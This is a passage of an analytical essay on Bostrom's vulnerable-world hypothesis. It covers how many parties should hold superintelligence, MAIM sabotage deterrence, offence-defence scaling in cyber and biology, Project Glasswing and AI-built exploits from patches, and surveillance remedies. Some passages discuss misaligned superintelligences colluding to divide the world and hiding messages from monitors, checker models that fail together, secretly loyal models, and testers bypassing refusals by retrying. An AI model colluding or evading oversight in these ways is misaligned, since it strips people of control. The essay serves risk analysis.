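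The formula uses c/n because, with more holders, each would have a smaller share of the power and more rivals who could resist. But nobody has shown that doubling the number of holders halves the risk. The risk might fall faster, perhaps as c/n², if several rivals could unite against a would-be dictator, or it might not fall at all if one holder was so far ahead that the others made no difference.

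| Holders | Risk if seizure falls as c/n | Risk if it falls as c/n² | Risk if it stays at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 28.1% |

A few holders are safer than one or 100 in the first two cases, but a single holder is safest in the last. With c/n, the safest number is roughly the square root of c/p when p is small. That number is seven if p is 0.2 per cent, three if p is 1 per cent, and about 32 if p is 0.01 per cent. If each holder is as likely to misuse the system as a sole holder is to seize power, a single holder is safest.

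The formula also treats the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship ten times worse than a devastating attack could multiply c by ten, which would raise the best number from seven to about 22. The formula therefore doesn't establish that the world ought to have seven superintelligences. It does show that people who agree about how both dangers work can still disagree completely about how widely to share AI, because those who mainly fear terrorists have a high p in mind and those who mainly fear dictators have a high c.

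### Would rival superintelligences keep one another in check?

The case for several holders depends on their ability to stop one another. A person who planned to take over the world with one of seven equally powerful superintelligences would have to overcome the other six, which could look for signs of the plot and help their own holders resist it. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar argument for publishing AI models. He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold malicious people in check.

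Holders of superintelligence can restrain one another best if they are about equally strong, and they may not be. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as that rival. If it doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable, and six rivals at the lower level might not be able to stop it even together. So the faster AI improves, the less protection people get from having several laboratories a few months apart.

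Rivals may also cooperate when they are supposed to be checking one another. Suppose two AI systems inspect the same work, and each has a 10 per cent chance of letting a dangerous flaw through. The chance that both let it through is 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but could be 10 per cent if they are copies of one model. Systems from different companies probably fall in between, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same data.

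That kind of shared failure can happen without a conspiracy, but systems with goals of their own might also conspire. Two misaligned superintelligences could decide that they would each do better by dividing the world between them than by helping people keep control of it. People could make this harder by training systems differently, limiting how they communicate and rewarding any that reported a plot. Conspirators with different goals would also have reason to betray each other. But these measures might fail against systems that could hide messages in ordinary work or inspect each other's software to check whether a promise was sincere. It is unclear whether superintelligences would be better at making deals or at undermining deals made by others.

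The human holders could collude too. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another's growing power, and they preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland. A balance of power among the holders of superintelligence would likewise not necessarily protect everyone else.

Rivals might also attack each other. If a holder could safely disable a rival's system, it would have an incentive to attack first, like a state that can safely launch a first strike. Superintelligence could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Bostrom notes that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing already threaten deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. Even a perfectly loyal superintelligence that could destroy its owner's enemies might be unable to protect its owner from their superintelligences.

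The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of holders: two holders form one pair, seven form 21, and 100 form 4,950. Suppose each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of fighting a devastating war. Adding this to the toy sum, with the original figures for p and c, raises the risk with seven holders from about 3 to about 5 per cent and lowers the safest number of holders from seven to four. If the holders were as unlikely to fight each other as Finland and Sweden, the extra risk would be very small.

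### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose to keep the balance by threatening sabotage, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

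Hendrycks and colleagues combine this with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In the toy sum, they want n to be small but greater than one. They also want states to agree in advance on which AI projects are threatening and how retaliation would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness, because sabotage is a much smaller punishment than nuclear war. Suppose that a state values winning the race to superintelligence at 100 and would lose 20 if its rivals wrecked its project. Trying to win is worthwhile unless the rivals have at least about an 83 per cent chance of stopping it. If failure meant a nuclear attack that the state valued at −1,000, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough to deter it. These figures are invented, but they show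 that MAIM needs very reliable spies and saboteurs, while nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is doubtful. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also doubts that MAIM would succeed.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph missile silos and new data centres, but not better algorithms. Outsiders could not check when Anthropic had originally planned to begin the training it postponed in 2026.

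It would be dangerous for a state either to miss a rival's bid for dominance or to see one where there was none. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid. Suppose also that the state's spies would detect 80 per cent of real bids, but would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. More than half of all alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another over a harmless project. A state that waited for better evidence would be more likely to act too late.

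*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares MAIM with a proposed international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That plan assumes that AI progress passes through a stage which other countries can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent AI more intelligent than people. MAIM seems to need the same assumptions. If a state could continue with a stolen copy of the model and a few hidden computers, bombing its largest data centre would only delay it.

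Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics partly by saying that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. They think no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. This is a good reason to agree on clearer rules for a confrontation that may happen regardless, but a weaker reason to expect the rules to keep the peace, since a threat that states are likely to make may still fail.

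### One project, several laboratories or open weights

People who want a single project have a partial precedent. Russell wanted an international body to be the sole holder of atomic energy, and according to Bostrom most of the scientists who built the first bomb favoured similar plans, though they had little say by then. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people, but it wanted the United States to win a race with China rather than to prevent a race, as Russell had wanted.

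A single project would have only one set of computers to guard and could take its time if it had no foreign rivals. It would also be the easiest arrangement for a president or a project director to abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would notice such an American project and would not passively accept it. A project under several governments would be less provocative, but those governments would have to agree on who could use the result.

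The leading American companies prefer to remain separate. In his 2026 essays, Amodei calls on them to slow down together and admit outside evaluators, and he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. This would keep the number of holders small without reducing it to one. But it would also leave a few executives with enormous power, and a common pace would be hard to maintain if any of them could break it. Lifland puts more weight on an international agreement, which could limit what everyone built without setting the number of companies.

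Supporters of open-weight models would let almost anyone hold a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile, because too much would depend on a few systems. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of leading models. Zuckerberg became more cautious in 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

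Open release has some advantages against a would-be dictator. Independent researchers can examine the model for secret loyalties, although they may not find them, and no company can suddenly cut off a whole country. But downloading a published model is free, and running many copies takes expensive data centres. Ten million people might be able to run one copy each, while five companies could run millions. Any of those ten million people could misuse the model, and if only one in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, at least one would almost certainly try something. Yet there might still be only five companies with enough copies to seize power. Open-weight models also usually lag behind the best private ones, so publishing them would not necessarily prevent a coup by whoever owned the best model.

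Open release is therefore a much better policy for models that can't help anyone kill millions than for a superintelligence that can. Developers can't take back a published model if they later discover that it has this ability.

### Who can stop the holder?

Safety depends on how well others can restrain the holders as well as on how many holders there are. A single project might answer to one director, or it might need the consent of a legislature, a court and an independent inspector before doing anything dangerous. If a plotter had an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of those three, the chance of corrupting all of them would be 0.1 per cent. In the toy sum, this would lower the risk with one holder from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent, below the 3 per cent for seven unaccountable holders.

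Real institutions are less independent than that, because the same party may control the legislature and appoint the judges and the inspector. If there were a 5 per cent chance of one person controlling all three, the risk would be a little over 5 per cent. That is still about half the risk of a single holder who answers to nobody, but the seven would be safer. The three bodies would also need their own experts and AI systems, because an inspector who relied on the project's superintelligence to explain what it was doing would be a weak check.

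More holders don't always mean more accountability. Seven companies might all use the same model, whose supplier had given it a secret loyalty, or they might all be in a country whose president could order them to hand over their systems. To count the real holders, a government would have to find out who could retrain each system and who could switch it off.

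## Can defence keep pace with attack?

Whether superintelligence makes the world vulnerable depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing or absorbing it. A fanatic with a powerful AI system is only a nuisance if all his attacks fail, and rival holders of superintelligence are less dangerous if each can protect itself from the others.

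A vulnerability ends once people can afford protection against it, but Bostrom allows that attack might keep the advantage even at technological maturity, when people have almost as much control over nature as possible. No new invention could then end the vulnerability, and people would have to control the technology permanently.

Weapons have improved enormously, but the rate at which people die in conflicts shows no clear long-run trend. Some people find this reassuring because it might mean that defence generally catches up with attack. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the offence-defence balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no country can reliably stop a large missile attack.

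### When both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much both sides invest, even if neither outspends the other. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Extending a wall from half of a border to the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful, because a half-wall achieves little when attackers can go round it. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, avoiding the Maginot Line, the fortifications France had built along part of its eastern border. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conflict would plausibly have gone noticeably better for the defenders if both sides had put twice the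 resources into it.

Their software example concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. The expected number left for the attacker to use is

S = A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. But if each finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

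Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions sufficient for this pattern, though it could also arise without them. Two of them are that the defence works wherever it is fully applied, and that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. In missile defence, the defender probably can't cover every point. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a warship can't fire enough of them to stop every missile, because they would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and the ship fires one at each incoming missile, on average two missiles in ten get through, and 200 in 1,000. More investment by both sides then keeps helping the attacker.

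Defence is more promising in software, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively if automated tools ever let defenders find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. But in their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it.

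### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a strong AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public could use it. These defenders were about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. On 7 April, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

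By late May, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and reuse. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious.

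Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14 per cent). Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. In the ten-flaw example, if both sides found every flaw but the defender had repaired only 14 per cent, the attacker would have 8.6 usable flaws instead of none. The true share patched was probably higher, since some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Many of the reports were also only a few weeks old.

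The head start clearly helped defenders remove flaws that attackers could otherwise have used, but it is much less clear whether it prevented any large attacks. Anthropic sells AI models and was reporting on its own programme, and nobody compared its partners with similar organizations that had no access. One partner, a bank, used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that is a single case.

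No one knows how many flaws remain, but comparing independent searches would give a rough estimate. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws; if only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated study they knew of supported him, though not conclusively. If he is still right, much software may be at the stage where extra effort on both sides helps the attacker.

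In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The project's 200 or so partners also protect the many others who use their software, but only if those users install the fixes.

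### Every repair is also a clue

When a company publishes a software fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the new one. This used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for instance, came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens this delay. They gave Mythos 18 Firefox repairs, and it produced one working attack in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release those repairs after adding them to its public code. Mythos also built eight attacks from 21 Windows repairs, at an average of about $2,000 each. Even a well-run system for managing Windows computers typically takes seven days to offer a repair to 90 per cent of them.

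Xiao and colleagues ran the Firefox tests on one component, not the whole browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. But criminals are also getting faster. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure.

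Defenders can't install every patch immediately. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test patches in case they crash something, and that many patches require them to take systems offline. Most attacks therefore use flaws that already have a patch the victim hasn't installed. If AI helps defenders publish ten times as many patches, it also gives attackers ten times as many clues about flaws to exploit, so finding flaws faster could make organizations that are slow to patch less safe for a while.

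Mozilla has responded by moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how organizations could use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the supplier. Xiao and colleagues suggest a more lasting remedy, rewriting critical software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. A company that does this doesn't have to patch flaws of those kinds one by one before attackers exploit them.

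### Vaccines and buildings

Biology is harder to defend than software, because vaccines have to be physically delivered to billions of people. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. About half of the world's people had received a full course of some Covid vaccine by the end of 2021. A superintelligence could have saved only a few days on the design. To save more time, it would have had to shorten trials, manufacturing and distribution.

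Governments and vaccine organizations aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. That would be a great improvement, but if cases of a disease doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, enough to go from one person to more than eight billion. The real number would be lower because people would isolate themselves and slow the spread. Still, a vaccine whose development began only after an attack would come too late for many people.

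Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest asking whether defenders could cover every point of attack. Vaccines alone are unlikely to do so, because defenders could not prepare one for every germ that somebody might design, and a designer could try to get round the vaccines that exist. Nielsen notes that researchers who altered mousepox eventually made it deadly even to vaccinated mice.

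Clean air might come closer, because filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne germs, including ones that nobody has identified. Like the safer programming languages, they remove a whole class of attacks at once. But they take time to install. A country that upgraded 2 per cent of its buildings each year would need 25 years to do half of them. It could distribute good masks much faster if it had already stockpiled them, though people would have to know about the outbreak before putting them on. AI could help by spotting unusual outbreaks sooner, but the buildings would still need upgrading.

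### Choosing what to invent first

When a defence takes years to build, people have to start before the threat arrives. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because they can still influence which technologies come first.

The principle makes no sense if inventors draw balls from the urn blindly, so Bostrom changes the metaphor. The balls now have different textures, which are correlated with their colours, so an inventor can feel a ball and guess whether it is dangerous before pulling it out. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along. Bostrom thinks researchers should avoid laser methods of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier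 to build. He thinks they should instead work on technologies such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

Bostrom rejects the argument that a scientist may as well make a dangerous discovery because somebody else will make it anyway. If the work doesn't affect the timing, he says, it is a waste of time, and if it does, even a month could matter. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month before a defence is ready. The risk is then about 22 per cent if the defence arrives 12 months after the technology, and about 11 per cent if it arrives after six.

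General-purpose AI is a difficult case, because a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Von Neumann feared that useful and harmful techniques in general were tied together in this way. Developers can't easily develop the defensive skill before the offensive one, but they can give defenders access to the model first, as Anthropic did.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called d/acc in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defensive, but also for decentralized and democratic. He wants people to speed up work on technologies such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, preferably ones that don't require a central authority. In January 2025 he added an emergency measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent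 for a year or two if people needed more time.

D/acc would make the world safer while leaving much of Bostrom's default condition in place. An air filter, for example, protects the people in a room without anyone having to watch them. D/acc would work best where such defences are possible. Buterin's emergency measure goes further, and would need the kind of global cooperation that the default condition lacks.

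Nielsen sees considerable overlap between the two proposals, and thinks both leave open how to make protective technology profitable. Protection is partly a public good, because people benefit from it without buying it. Suppose an air filter costs a shopkeeper $1,000 and saves him $300 in sick days, but saves his customers and their families $2,000. He would lose $700 by buying it, even though society as a whole would gain. Repairs to open-source software are slow for a similar reason, since many people rely on it but volunteers maintain much of it. By contrast, companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, although not all of them were serious.

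Governments could pay for the filter or adopt the "AI danger tax" that Nielsen suggests, which would be similar to a carbon tax and might also cover harm from open-weight models. Such a tax would be hard to set, because AI models can also bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, and the worst harms may lie in the future. A tax based on past harm would do little to prevent a first catastrophe.

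### How long the head start lasts

A defence has to be in place before a dangerous capability spreads from the leading developers to everyone. Open-weight models offer one way to measure how long that takes. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The lag on cyber tasks may be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organizations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag has grown, but they give no sign that it is still shrinking.

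| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| AI turns a published Firefox repair into a working attack | Under 1 hour at best |
| A patch reaches 90% of centrally managed Windows computers | About 7 days |
| Maintainers repair a serious flaw that Mythos found | About 2 weeks |
| Mozilla gets a published repair into a Firefox release | 19 days (median) |
| Open-weight models catch up with closed ones overall | About 4 months |
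| Open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Regulators authorize a Covid vaccine after scientists publish the virus's sequence | About 11 months |
| Half the world's people receive a full course of Covid vaccine | About 2 years |

A lag of several months is long enough to repair any one software flaw, but defenders have thousands to repair. Anthropic estimated in May that its open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if maintainers had patched all 75 in the first six weeks of the programme, they would have to work about 12 times as fast to fix 3,900 within six months. In biology, a four-month lag would end before a vaccine was ready, even if it were developed as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines were in 2020. However, the measurements of the lag don't cover biological skills, and an attacker would still need to do laboratory work.

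The lag between open and closed models may also be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate it by almost a factor of two, although the private tests may exaggerate it if the companies hosting open models run them badly. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI, judged GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's comparison, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

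One worrying skill, turning software fixes into attacks, spread quickly. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had published Firefox results for Mythos less than five months earlier. The tests were not identical, but defenders who had expected years to prepare would have been badly mistaken.

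Open-weight models also have few effective safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but testers could get past the refusals by trying again. Some open-weight models need powerful computers at first, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. The theft of a closed model could end the head start immediately.

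A lead of a few months could also become less useful to defenders as AI improves faster. If capability doubled every year, defenders with a four-month lead would be preparing for attackers whose models were about 1.3 times as capable as those already in circulation. If it doubled every month, those models would be 16 times as capable, and defenders such as hospitals would still have only four months to prepare.

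### When one gap is enough

AI-assisted defence could succeed against almost every threat and still fail to protect civilization. Suppose there are 20 ways to devastate civilization, and the chance of developing a defence in time is 95 per cent for each, independent of the others. The chance of having all 20 defences in time is then only 36 per cent. If superintelligence discovered another 20 ways with the same odds, the chance would fall to 13 per cent. Attackers would also look for the weakest point, so excellent computer security might lead them to try biological attacks instead.

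Defence may be weakest at organizations that can't change quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both can be right, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers, whom most hospitals lack. Many factories and medical devices also run software that their owners can update only during planned maintenance.

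Defence would fail against what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, which no other invention could counter. It could also fail if defenders depended on AI systems that shared a hidden fault or that attackers had secretly altered. If people insisted on approving every action by a defensive system, it could react only as fast as they did, while an attacker's system would have no such delay.

A single gap in defences matters much less where people can recover from the damage. A power company that keeps spare transformers and staff who can restart the grid by hand may recover from a successful attack in days, and a hospital with paper records can keep treating patients. These precautions don't require anyone to find the flaw first. Preparing to recover offers much less protection against a germ that spreads from person to person, because the harm keeps growing after a single failure. Defenders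 therefore have the most reason to prepare early for threats that can copy themselves.

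## Ways of making a vulnerable world safe

When there is no affordable defence, people can still prevent a catastrophe by changing the world order. Bostrom calls this stabilization and considers four ways to do it: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing individuals far more effectively, and building global institutions that can make states cooperate.

| Route | Type-1: easy destruction | Type-2a: incentives on powerful actors | Type-2b: many small harms | Type-0: hidden risk |
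|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Helps if ingredients or skills are scarce | Helps if rivals stop too | Helps if people have an alternative | Helps only if somebody suspects the danger |
| Change motives | Helps little | Helps considerably | Helps little | Does not help |
| Preventive policing | Main remedy | Helps little and may do harm | Sometimes necessary | Helps little |
| Global governance | Makes reluctant states police their residents | Main remedy | Makes every state do its part | Lets everyone wait, if they see a reason to |

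Bostrom says little about how policing or global governance would work against Type-0, so those two entries are inferences.

### Why bans and persuasion are not enough

Stopping all invention would require nearly everyone in the world to comply, and would cause permanent stagnation. Bostrom is more hopeful about narrow restrictions. For example, governments could make laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored companies, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

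Knowledge is harder to restrict than equipment. American agencies tried and failed to block the publication of strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s. A debate among scientists about whether to withhold some bird flu research drew attention to the results. Bostrom points out that successful secrecy might leave no public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it has been. But keeping a discovery secret does not stop others from making it independently.

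Ćirković would rather control invention at its source than police people afterwards. He cites the "tech locks" in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, which keep each community at the level of technology it has chosen. The locks rely on a complete version of the map he wants researchers to draw. Real regulators would need that map and would also have to make the locks hold in every country, against people who wanted to break them. A ban on a very dangerous technology would therefore still need policing and global governance.

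Better motives would help most where the outcome depends on only a few governments, and least where a handful of fanatics could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that a slightly kinder public might be more willing to support strong institutions.

Bostrom considers policing and global governance more general because neither requires anyone to predict which invention will be dangerous. A state that could reliably stop any act that nearly everybody condemns would be ready for home-made nuclear bombs, engineered germs and weapons nobody has thought of. An institution that could bind every state would be ready for any new arms race. He thinks the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue inventing. He allows that either could backfire, for instance if leaders with total surveillance took more foolish risks.

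The global institution could be much narrower than a full world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave taxes, schools and most trade to individual countries. Under the hypothesis, a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough, even if no one considered it legitimate.

### The High-tech Panopticon

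Bostrom imagines a modern Panopticon to show what very effective policing might involve. The original was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any prisoner at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs work out what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer may then send a drone or a police unit, or ask the wearer to explain.

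People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

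False alarms would probably be manageable too. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, officers would have to check about 22 million false alarms a day. At five minutes each, this would take nearly 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Missed attacks are a much harder problem. The software would have to catch almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual, and those people would know they were being monitored. There would also be very few real attacks to train it on.

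Even perfect surveillance would help only if attackers needed time to prepare and their preparations looked different from innocent activity. The police could probably stop a bomb that took a week to build, but not one that took ten seconds to make from objects in a kitchen.

Alternatives to watching everyone could be cruder. Bostrom expects that if attackers destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Making only suspects wear tags would be milder, but it would miss any plotter the police had no reason to suspect.

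### Who controls the cameras?

A government with the power to stop every bomber can also suppress all protest. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew that a camera recorded everything they said might become guarded and conventional. Ćirković fears that repression might also create more people who want to destroy civilization.

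A harmful ideology could likewise capture a world government and forbid experiments with better ways to live. During the Cold War, Germans could compare life in the East and the West, and millions moved. Under a single world government, nobody could make such a comparison or leave.

A government might try to avoid these dangers by building the cameras but keeping them switched off until an emergency. Bostrom recognizes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch them on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for years, the system "would be difficult to dismantle", and somebody might eventually abuse it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence.

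Bostrom's main argument for building the system early anyway is that people may not get enough warning to build it later. A reliable system would take many years to set up, but a blogger could publish a simple method of mass destruction within days of the discovery behind it. International agreements are also slow, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it stopped a government from building something worse in a panic. But the project might also give a panicking government a finished system to take over.

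Nobody knows how likely a sudden Type-1 disaster is, or how likely it is that someone would seize a standby system and use it to set up a dictatorship. Suppose the chances are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent a year. Over 50 years, they would be about 40 and 22 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the system would be worth building as long as it prevented well over half of the disasters. If the dictatorship would last forever, the system would probably not be worth building.

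### Can surveillance be made safe?

One way to reduce the risk of abuse is what Bostrom calls structured transparency. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make this feasible, but leaves open how likely it is to work.

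Requiring more permissions makes a system harder to abuse but more likely to reject justified requests. Suppose five bodies hold keys, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, and each approves a justified request 95 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, the dictator has a one in 100,000 chance of controlling the system, but the system rejects 23 per cent of justified requests. If any three are enough, the dictator's chance rises to about 0.9 per cent, and the system rejects about 0.1 per cent of justified requests. A system meant to stop nearly every attack could not reject 23 per cent of justified requests, so it would have to require fewer permissions and accept a higher risk of abuse.

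Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. "Provably" here means with very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible.

He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, because safe designs help only if the people building superintelligence choose to use them. Surveillance can find those who don't. Surveillance also tends toward monopoly more than computing does, so one good system could cover everybody. But that monopoly also makes surveillance very dangerous if the wrong people control it.

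Nielsen is encouraged by how badly governments have designed surveillance. Most systems had little outside supervision and no effective competition, and they rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so there may be easy improvements. He also wonders why abuses by Apple seem to be rare, even though it knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Part of the answer is probably that Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can leave, neither of which would be true of a Panopticon. His other example, the messaging app Signal, protects its users by collecting almost nothing about them, so it doesn't show that people could safely run a system that monitored everything.

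He has only sketched the idea, and he remains extremely hesitant about Bostrom's remedy. He suspects there are other ways out. Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis is one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more likely. He does not say whether they would be desirable overall. For now, Bostrom suggests starting with smaller measures, such as tracking biological equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and improving protection for whistleblowers.

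### What superintelligence would change

An aligned superintelligence might make all four routes more effective. It could recognize dangerous lines of research before anyone pursued them, which would provide the map Ćirković describes. It might also be able to talk people out of extremism, but a government that controlled it could use the same ability to weaken opposition to itself.

The change in policing would be greater. In 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and 180,000 informants to watch some 16 million East Germans. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 135 million people, any of whom might refuse an order or reveal a secret. AI could replace nearly all of them. A camera around a user's neck can show what he types, but not what an AI system in a data centre is planning. A superintelligence could also monitor such systems, whose work might be too fast or too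 complicated for people to follow.

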